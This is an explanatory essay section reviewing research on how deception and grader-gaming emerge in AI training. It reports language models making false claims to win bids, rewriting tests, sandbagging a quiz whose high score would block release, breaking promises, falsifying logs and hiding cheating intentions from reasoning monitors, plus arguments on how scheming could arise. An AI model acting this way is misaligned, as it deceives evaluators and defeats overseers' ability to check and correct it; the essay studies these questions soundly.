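Two papers from 2026 apply evolutionary ideas directly to AI systems. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real skills, costs and delivery times. In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but charges $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say. Another language model, which has access to the private profiles, counts the bidders' false claims.

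After a bidding session, the model reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy. The table gives the results when its instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Win rate before revision | Win rate after | Turns with a false claim before | Turns with a false claim after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
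| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Both deception and win rates rose for all six models. But the "before" figures match those that Ying and colleagues report for single-turn bidding, where the two bidders' win rates add up to 12% at most. The client apparently rejected both bidders most of the time, despite being instructed to name a winner. In longer debates one bidder always won, so bidders averaged 50% without revising their strategies. If the researchers tested the revised strategies in longer debates, the change of format could account for much of the rise in win rates.

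The paper also can't show how deception begins, because the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything. Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Each model revised its strategy only once, but testing that claim would require a population in which honest and deceptive strategies compete over many generations.

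Deception was not always the better way to win. In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, Gemini won every contract after receiving advice to be honest. The advice didn't make it honest, though, because fewer of its turns contained false claims but it made more false claims in total. Strategies revised with encouragement to deceive carried over better to new scenarios. The conditions favoured deception from the start, since the client could not check any claim and bidders had no lasting reputation to lose.

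Revising a strategy also differs from training, because only the written instructions changed. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same. The model was choosing among things it could already do, which is closer to Belle changing her tactics after Rock found the food than to a population of robots evolving new connections. In a production training run, the grader's scores would change the weights.

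### When both capability and deception pay

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, which determines that system's fitness. Unlike a random mutation, a redesign can change everything at once, so Harris represents the possible programs as a branching tree with no way back to an earlier program.

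Fitness need not rise in such a tree, since a system could keep designing worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has reached. A locked lineage with a fitness of 10 outgrows one with a fitness of 9 by a factor of almost 200 in 50 generations. Harris proves that, under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest value any lineage can reach.

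Suppose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 6 and deception at most 4, the maximum fitness is 10. A population with an average fitness of 9.9 must get at least 3.9 from deception, because capability can't contribute more than 6. As average fitness approaches 10, both parts must approach their limits.

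This result also depends on the assumption that systems inherit capability and deception independently and can combine any level of one with any level of the other. If each design instead had ten units of effort to divide between them, and each unit added 1 to fitness when used for capability but only 0.5 when used for deception, the fittest design would use none for deception. The result could also change if evaluators learned to spot deception and withdrew resources from deceivers, which the model leaves out. Harris calls the model extremely simplified, and it assumes that deceptive designs can arise and that deception increases fitness.

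Harris suggests allocating resources by objective, automated measures instead of human judgment. Systems could still exploit flaws in the measures, but the change might remove the selection for deceiving people in particular. Ofria's test was automated and measured copying speed, which is objective, yet his organisms still evolved to pass it by behaving differently during the test than elsewhere.

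## Arguments about whether training could reach scheming in small steps

Ofria's digital organisms came to evade his test through random mutations. Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which calculates what to change.

The training program estimates how much a tiny increase in each of a language model's billions of weights would raise or lower the model's score on a batch of tasks. The list of these estimates is the gradient. The program then moves all the weights slightly in the directions that improve the score, and repeats this thousands of times. This is a bit like climbing a hill in thick fog by feeling which way the ground slopes. A climber who does this can get stuck on a low hill, and training can likewise get stuck where no small change to the weights improves the score, even if very different weights would score higher.

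A model in training may therefore face the same problem as the half-banded fly. Carlsmith argues that training can't jump to a scheming model just because a schemer would score well. For training to produce one, either a series of tiny changes must lead there, each raising reward, or the goal that motivates scheming must arise for some other reason.

### Two origins of long-term goals

An episode is the period over which training rewards the consequences of a model's actions. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, since otherwise it has no use for power after the episode ends. Carlsmith describes two ways a model could develop such a goal.

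In the first, the goal arises by chance and training then reinforces it. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins. Before the model knows there are other episodes, "get gold coins now" and "get gold coins over all time" lead to the same behaviour, so rewards for collecting coins strengthen whichever goal it has. If its goal is to get coins over all time, it may later learn how training works, realise that it will get the most coins by surviving training with its goal intact, and start gaming its training.

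A model's goals may not have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem could still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. But training penalises such a goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. In Carlsmith's example, the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, and it scores badly. Developers can also offer a model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and train it not to accept. This works best before the model understands its training, because afterwards a schemer might refuse the offer so as not to reveal that it has long-term goals.

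In the second way, training creates the long-term goal because that goal makes the model game its training and so score better. Only this version needs a path of small steps.

### From coins now to coins for all time

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (posted as evhub, 2022), the AI researcher Evan Hubinger argues that the path could be very short. By the time a model understands its training, it may know what its developers reward, even if its own goals don't fully match. For example, it may pursue round gold things while knowing that only coins are rewarded. Training could correct the goal bit by bit, or it could remove the goal's time limit, which Hubinger calls "a really short and simple modification". In that case, the model's existing ability to plan would lead it to use everything it knows about the grader, since scoring well protects its goal.

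But a change that can be described briefly may not be a small change to the weights. Suppose the model cares about coins for the next hour, and training extends this to two hours. If the model has no chance of escaping its developers' control within two hours, the extra hour gives it no reason to game its training, so its reward doesn't rise and the gradient doesn't push towards the change. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. It's hard to think of a tiny change to his brain that would make him devote himself to the distant future.

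Training may also have to change more than the model's goal. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk points out that what a model learns from short tasks may depend on time. For example, wrapping up its work is useful only near the end of a task, and it isn't clear what a long-term version of that habit would be.

Needing two changes at once can create a valley, where reward falls before it rises. Suppose gaming requires both a long-term goal of strength a and a habit of reasoning about training of strength b, each between 0 and 1, and raises reward by a × b. Starting from zero, strengthening either one alone gains nothing. If each also reduces reward by a tenth of its strength, because it wastes effort, then strengthening them equally lowers reward at first and raises it above its starting level only once both exceed 0.2.

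*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its own actions. If a strategy requires an unusual action three times in a row, and the program takes that action only 1% of the time, it will complete the full sequence about once in a million tries. The gradient reflects the effect of taking the action once, but almost none of the effect of taking it three times in a row.

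In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues on related grounds that the properties a model needs for this kind of deception are unlikely to develop in the right order.

Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that training couldn't reach scheming in small steps, but doesn't think it is decisive. People also doubted that eyes could evolve through small improvements, and they were wrong. Because a model has billions of weights, training can change it in many different directions, so there may be a route to scheming even if the way looks blocked.

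Also, many different goals could motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to whatever goal the model has. Carlsmith compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the restaurant nearest to a given house is probably Chinese. But early training has already pushed the model towards what the developers reward. If they reward it for getting gold coins and it has learned to want round gold things, correcting that goal may be easier than turning a mix of short-term habits into a long-term plan.

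Even with these arguments, estimating the chance of scheming takes a lot of judgement. Carlsmith gives about a 25% chance that fairly standard training would produce a schemer, if the model is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, Hubinger gives about a 90% chance of deceptive alignment, his term for much the same thing, if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely. He asks readers not to take the number too seriously.

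The two origins can also combine. A long-term curiosity might arise as one weak motive among many and cause a little gaming. Once the reasoning behind that gaming works, each small increase in its influence raises reward slightly, so training can keep strengthening it gradually. Carlsmith counts this as closer to the first origin. It also resembles the two-step hypothesis, except that the first step need not be large.

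### Random mutations and calculated gradients

Unlike a mutation, which arises whether or not it helps, a gradient step is calculated to help. The contrast is weaker for whole populations, whose average traits can move gradually toward higher fitness, as Fisher described, even though mutations are undirected. Grimmer (2026) notes in *Direct From Darwin* that a standard equation for the evolution of traits is a form of gradient ascent. He also proves that ordinary gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution in an asexual population if programmers add a particular kind of random noise.

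Evolution and training still differ in the individual steps they take. A single mutation can change a butterfly's whole wing pattern, and the mutant can found a new form while the rest of the population stays the same. Training usually has only one current model, and each update changes its parameters only a little. But training makes better use of tiny advantages. A mutation that helps very slightly usually disappears by chance while it is rare, whereas a gradient step includes slight improvements along with large ones.

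Training has its own version of genetic drift, because each gradient comes from a limited sample of attempts. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) describes a simple planning task in which eight training runs committed to the same short-sighted strategy within the first 1% of training. Two others escaped it, apparently because their first update happened to go in a different direction. Chance can therefore determine which strategy a model learns, at least early in training, though this system was much simpler than a language model.

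### How behaviour can leap

The small-steps objection is weaker when the model generates its own attempts, as it does in reinforcement learning. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one of its attempts may contain a complete strategy that the model rarely uses. For instance, it might rewrite the tests that check its answer instead of solving a programming problem. If this scores well, training makes the whole strategy more likely, and the model needn't first go through a stage in which it half-rewrites the tests and fails.

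Sampling can therefore produce a new behaviour in one step, somewhat as a large mutation can produce a new wing pattern, but only if the model tries that behaviour often enough. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs in which two sizes of language model solved coding problems with deliberate loopholes. The runs averaged about 60,000 attempts each. A strategy that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts would therefore appear about six times per run, even if training never reinforced it. One that it tries once in a million would appear in only about one run in 17.

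Once training rewards a strategy, its steady growth can look like a sudden jump. Suppose the model starts by using the strategy in 1 attempt in 10,000, and each update multiplies the odds of using it by 1.1 on average. If the developers save a copy at the start and after every 50 updates, the first four copies will use the strategy in 0.01%, 1.2%, 58% and 99% of attempts. The behaviour seems to appear suddenly between the second and third copies, although its odds grew at the same rate throughout.

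Deng and colleagues found that models which exploited the loopholes more often at the start didn't always reach a 50% rate of exploitation sooner. The timing also depended on the training settings and on chance. Their simulator, which tracks how common each kind of behaviour is, but not the model's weights, predicted the typical timing for new settings with an error of about 11%. This suggests that much of the process works like selection among behaviours.

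Reinforcement learning may leave many of a model's weights effectively unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. When developers instead train a model to copy examples, most weights change. A more careful count in *The Path Not Taken* (2025) puts the unchanged share at 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning, and typically at 0.6% to 18.8% for copying.

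Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread across nearly all parts of the model, so they aren't a counterpart of a large-effect locus. The concentration is clearer in the model's behaviour. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the gains from reinforcement learning to a minority of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and especially to rare ones. An unlikely token near the start of an answer can change the rest of it.

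However, sampling explains training gaming better than it explains scheming. A grader normally scores a model's output, so a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants power later can earn the same score with the same answer. If a model happens to write a plan for gaining power and then answers well, training may reinforce the plan along with the answer. But training would reinforce a simpler thought, such as "what will the grader accept?", at least as much.

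### What the model and the grader already have

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including stories about deception and papers about machine learning. This gives it ideas to draw on, whereas a hoverfly's ancestors had no idea of a wasp. Hubinger points out that a model has to know how training works to predict machine learning papers. Carlsmith adds that it may still not know that it is itself a model in training.

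Training can connect and strengthen existing abilities, much as the *Gorteria* daisy reuses a root gene in its petals. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how strategies a model tries early can crowd out others in a "rich-get-richer" process, so what the model learned in pretraining may affect the result long afterwards.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, applies similar mathematics to reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Thinking about the grader may help with many kinds of task, while a trick specific to one kind helps only with that kind. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, and practice at reward-seeking on one is half as useful for each of the others as for that one, reward-seeking gets about 50 times as much effective practice as a trick that never transfers. In the post's simulations, the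 rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over. Those simulations assume reward-seeking has an advantage to begin with, which may not be true of real training.

Graders also have weaknesses before any model exploits them, as receivers do in sensory exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models with graders that had known biases. The models tended to exploit biases about tone and wording early in training, and later a bias towards answers that praised themselves. Training can move a model towards a tone that the grader overrates even if the model has no information that a grader exists.

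An unreliable grader can also remove a valley that a strict one would create. If a model's first attempts at deception are clumsy and a strict grader catches them, they score worse than honest failure and training suppresses them. An unreliable grader rewards even clumsy attempts. But a strict grader may not be enough to prevent deception, because a model can learn about people and become persuasive through honest work, so it may already be good at deceiving when it first tries.

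How much reward honest work earns also matters. This is the height of the honest peak, and it depends partly on how hard the tasks are. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that had switched to solving problems properly later went back to cheating. They went back sooner when the researchers limited how many correct answers could count in each update. With easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them properly, but the other still went back to cheating.

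### What each pattern predicts

Developers often save copies of a model during training, so they have something like the complete series of ancestors that butterfly researchers lack. For each of the five ways deception begins in nature, the table lists what developers should find in those copies if training gaming began that way. These predictions are inferences from the biological cases, not published findings about AI models.

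| Pattern | What successive saved versions should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps | Gaming increases gradually, and each increase raises reward | Intermediate versions score worse than earlier ones |
| A leap, then refinement | A crude form of gaming becomes common within a few updates, then gets more reliable or harder to spot | Gaming is already polished when it first appears |
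| Exploiting a grader's flaw | Outputs shift towards whatever the grader overrates, whether or not the model knows about the grader | The shift also occurs with a grader that lacks the flaw |
| Tactical deception | Later versions misuse normally honest acts, such as reporting success, and adjust to what they learn about the grader | The model carries on unchanged when told that the grader can now check |
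| Sincere false belief | Versions increasingly overrate their own work where that earns reward, and their internal workings agree with what they say | The model internally registers a fault that it denies |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, because rapid growth between saved copies looks like a leap. To tell them apart, researchers could save copies more often, or sample an early version many thousands of times to see whether it already used the strategy. If it did, they should also check how well developed the strategy was. A crude version that improves later fits the two-step hypothesis, while a complete one suggests that pretraining had already supplied it.

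Changing what a model believes about the grader can show whether it belongs in the third row or the fourth. A model that exploits a flaw only by habit (third row) should behave much the same until the rewards change, while one that uses knowledge about the grader (fourth row) should change its behaviour on the first attempt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison to measure reward-seeking. A model could start in the third row and move to the fourth, just as a baboon whose scream happened to work might start using screams as a tactic.

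The last row would be the hardest to establish. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems may face closer scrutiny for lies than people do, especially if researchers learn to detect lies from a model's internal workings. Training might then favour systems that sincerely but wrongly believe they share their developers' aims. He therefore advises developers to use lie detectors for testing and not to train models against them.

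A self-deceived model can still be a schemer under Carlsmith's definition, but only if some process inside it games its training to gain power and would act when an opportunity came. If the model holds the false belief so fully that it would no longer look for or take such an opportunity, it isn't scheming.

None of the five patterns alone reveals why a model wants a high score. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, near the end of a stage of reinforcement learning. The post argues that the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is", though many readers concluded that the model simply wanted reward in each episode. To find out, researchers would have to offer a model a chance to gain power by giving up reward, but a schemer that suspected a test would decline the offer.

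## Measurements of grader-directed behaviour during model training

Over one stretch of reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3 wrote more and more about how someone might be grading or watching its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) measured this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, using versions of o3 saved before any safety training. They call such reasoning "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

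o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an automated monitor searched that text for metagaming. It became more common both on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which o3 suspected such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training had included no alignment tests, so o3 can't have learned this by practising on them.

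Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify safety logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of its reasoning hardly changed. Incentives did affect how much o3 reasoned about being evaluated. In another test, o3 learned that a score above some threshold would block its release, and this reasoning increased over training. There was no such increase when a score below the threshold would block release. If o3 mentioned evaluation only out of a fixed verbal habit, the habit would probably have appeared in both versions.

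While o3's reasoning about graders increased, its rate of misconduct fluctuated but ended close to where it began in a test where it could lie to a safety board about its earlier answers. Successful cheating also stayed very rare in the training tasks, so o3 probably didn't start reasoning about graders because cheating had been rewarded, at least during this stretch.

Later training, which included safety training, had very different effects on different tests:

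| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misconduct before | Misconduct in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Falsifying safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the log test, o3 may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which.

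### When training penalises the written reasoning

Training can teach a model to stop writing about something it still does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model stopped revealing its intention and kept cheating. They therefore advise developers not to train strongly against what a model writes in its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya see a similar risk in training directly against metagaming.

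The penalty depended on what the model wrote about cheating, so training changed what it wrote. Similarly, the robots evolved to dim their lights near food because the light attracted competitors. Neither case requires a plan to conceal anything. The model's behaviour fits the exploitation of a grader's flaw better than tactical deception, although a model that understood the penalty might behave the same way.

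### Is metagaming a clear enough idea to measure?

A critic has objected online that the definition of metagaming depends on something the model can't see. The definition covers reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, but only the person who wrote the task knows what that story includes. Two people could set the same problem and disagree about whether the model should think about how its answer will be marked.

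One of the published examples supports this objection. o3 had to say whether a text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". That question is hard to answer without wondering who wrote it and why, yet Schoen and Nitishinskaya present o3's reasoning as metagaming. Other cases are clearer, such as the quiz, where o3 was told not to use code for its calculations and considered whether someone reading the conversation would catch it if it did. The objection casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the trend, because the researchers judged early and late versions of o3 on the same tasks.

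The critic also distinguishes reflexes, such as repeating a stock phrase after the user has explained that it doesn't work, from flexible pursuit of reward, where the model tries something else. The critic accepts that models do both, but thinks flexible pursuit appears mainly in tasks that look like graded exercises. Metagaming does seem rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

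### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

If a model can act on a belief without writing it down, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on its written reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader and watched what they did. The method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of invented memos, articles and papers which state, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
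2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI model acting on those wants, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested.

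The documents give the grader and another party opposing preferences because a model that learns only what one party wants can assume that others want the same thing. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team also tested a version of the open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on tasks where it could cheat by altering the tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted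 one style choice by 33 percentage points in the original model and by 86 in the cheating version.

They then applied the method to four saved versions of o3, again from before safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Later versions differed much less from earlier ones when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

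Højmark and colleagues tested honesty in only two of the versions, an early one and a late one. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then faced a task that it couldn't finish without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
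| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The first belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

The late version's rate was already close to the 87% before it had read any of the documents. So it may have behaved all along as if the grader wanted the task finished by any means, and changed its behaviour only when it came to believe otherwise.

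This is the best evidence so far that a model's deception can resemble tactical deception. The documents gave no rewards, so a model that broke promises purely out of habit should have behaved much the same under either belief. The result fits less well with Trivers's idea that deceivers first deceive themselves. In one transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, o3 wrote "This is explicit deception" before breaking its promise.

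Højmark and colleagues examined several other possible explanations for the trend, including that later versions absorb documents better, or that they reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. They found that none accounted for the change. But the evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have had side effects.

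### What a handful of saved versions can show

Four rising measurements could result from o3 changing smoothly or in three jumps, one in each interval. The honesty test has only two measurements, so it can't show how the results changed between them.

Averaging also makes the change look smoother. If o3 had switched abruptly to the grader's side on each of the 14 sets of tasks, but at a different time on each, the average would have risen in 14 small steps. Someone who saw only four points from that rise could easily think it was gradual. An evolutionary tree can hide an abrupt change for a similar reason, because it estimates an ancestor's traits by averaging those of its descendants.

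A behaviour whose odds grow steadily can also seem to appear suddenly between two saved copies. To check for a jump, researchers could test a version from the middle of the interval with the largest rise, then repeat this in whichever half contains more of the rise. Five rounds would narrow the search to about 3% of the original interval. If most of the rise still fell within it, the change was sharp. This is laborious when each new version needs 36 trained copies, but testing a single style choice with one pair of parties would need only two.

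Comparisons of models before and after training have the same limit. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models in settings where an unintended action, such as inventing a summary of a missing article, would score well. The versions with more reinforcement learning took such actions 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, perhaps because developers had trained these models heavily on code.

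These results come from several developers' models, so the effect isn't unique to o3. But some of the earlier versions couldn't do the tasks well enough to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect a greater ability to cheat rather than a greater inclination. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether gaming grows smoothly or surges at certain points.

### Sharp onsets in other systems

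Researchers who measure more often sometimes find sudden changes. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often its answer stayed the same. That share was between 75% and 78% for about the first 16 training updates, then rose to about 91% within roughly a dozen more. A second run with different random choices followed almost the same curve.

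The change sped up, and steady growth in the odds can't explain it. For the share to rise from about 77% to 91% in a dozen updates, the odds had to grow by about 10% per update. If they had grown at that rate throughout, the share would have been only about 42% at the start.

In Xu's study, though, training amplified an existing tendency that the reward had failed to discourage, rather than creating a new shortcut. Three-quarters of the time, the model's answers already stayed the same after the shuffling, either because it guessed or because many questions didn't depend on the order of events. The amplification didn't require the model to have any concept of a grader, and it matches the exploitation of a receiver's weakness, with a sudden onset.

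Xu also tried to stop the shortcut by penalising correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the sharp rise, but stayed around 78% to 88% when it began afterwards. Closer watching by the model may not explain all of the fall, because the penalty was strong enough that a correct answer that ignored the order of events earned less reward than a wrong one. In a full run with the penalty, accuracy was 61% instead of 82%. Xu tested only one model, so the timing may not carry over to others.

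A much simpler system shows how sudden improvements can follow one another without a fitness valley. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to guide a simulated mouse to cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the others. At first, the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it still headed for the top-left corner, but passed through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

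Between these stages, the mouse's results hardly changed for long periods and then improved quickly. Each improvement came with a jump in an estimate of how complex the network's strategy was. Elliott and colleagues explain this with an idealised learner that weighs performance against simplicity. The learner switches to a more complex strategy after about n attempts, where

n / log n = extra complexity / improvement in average reward

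If the extra complexity is 10, the switch comes after about 650 attempts when the improvement is 0.1, and after about 1,460 when it is 0.05. By this reasoning, a model might quite suddenly adopt a complicated way of gaming its grader once it had enough evidence that gaming worked better. How closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner is still unknown.

Behaviour can also change suddenly without a sudden change in the weights. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, in 13 language models, a single main direction of change in the weights accounted for over 99% of the gains in reasoning, and that training moved the weights along it at a steady rate. If a model uses whichever of two strategies it rates more highly, and training steadily raises the lower rating, its behaviour will flip when that rating passes the other. A sharp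 onset is therefore poor evidence for anything like a large mutation.

### Why traits spread in training

A rise in reasoning about graders doesn't prove that such reasoning helps a model score well. Biologists have an equation for this problem, named after George Price. If offspring resemble their parents, it gives the change in a trait's average over one generation as

change in average = covariance of trait and offspring number / average offspring number

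*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with a model's attempts in place of organisms. As a simplified example, suppose that 10% of attempts mention the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If attempts reproduce in proportion to their success rate, the share that mention the grader rises to about 11.8% in one round. It rises just as much if mentioning the grader has no effect on success but happens to be more common in careful attempts.

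A toy experiment in the study rewarded a hidden quality of each action and tracked a trait that earned no reward itself. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with the quality and declined when the correlation was negative, as the equation predicted. When no available action displayed the trait, it could not change, however useful it might have been. This limit is less strict for a language model because its behaviours share the same weights, so training one can alter another.

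Researchers can test whether a trait contributes to reward or is only a passenger by suppressing it and seeing whether reward falls. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic did something like this with its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore seems to have contributed to reward, at least in that model.

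*Physics of RL* predicts that varied training will favour reward-seeking, because a trait that contributes to reward should spread further if it helps with many kinds of task. This prediction covers which strategy will win, but not whether it will take over gradually or suddenly.

### Is any of this scheming?

None of these studies shows a model gaming ordinary training to gain power later, as Carlsmith's definition of scheming requires. The nearest case is the quiz in which a high score would block o3's release. The released version of o3 did badly on purpose in 10.8% of attempts, apparently in part because of what a high score would mean for its release or its abilities, which is a motive beyond the task itself. But the threat was part of the test, and the result doesn't show that o3 had earned its rewards in training with its later release in mind.

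The belief experiments with o3 leave its motive open. A model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to later influence would both break the promise if they believed the grader rewarded doing so. They should behave differently once they believe the grader's verdict can no longer affect what happens to them, because the second would then have no reason to please the grader. Researchers could try to instil that belief with the same kind of documents, provided the model didn't recognise them as part of a test.
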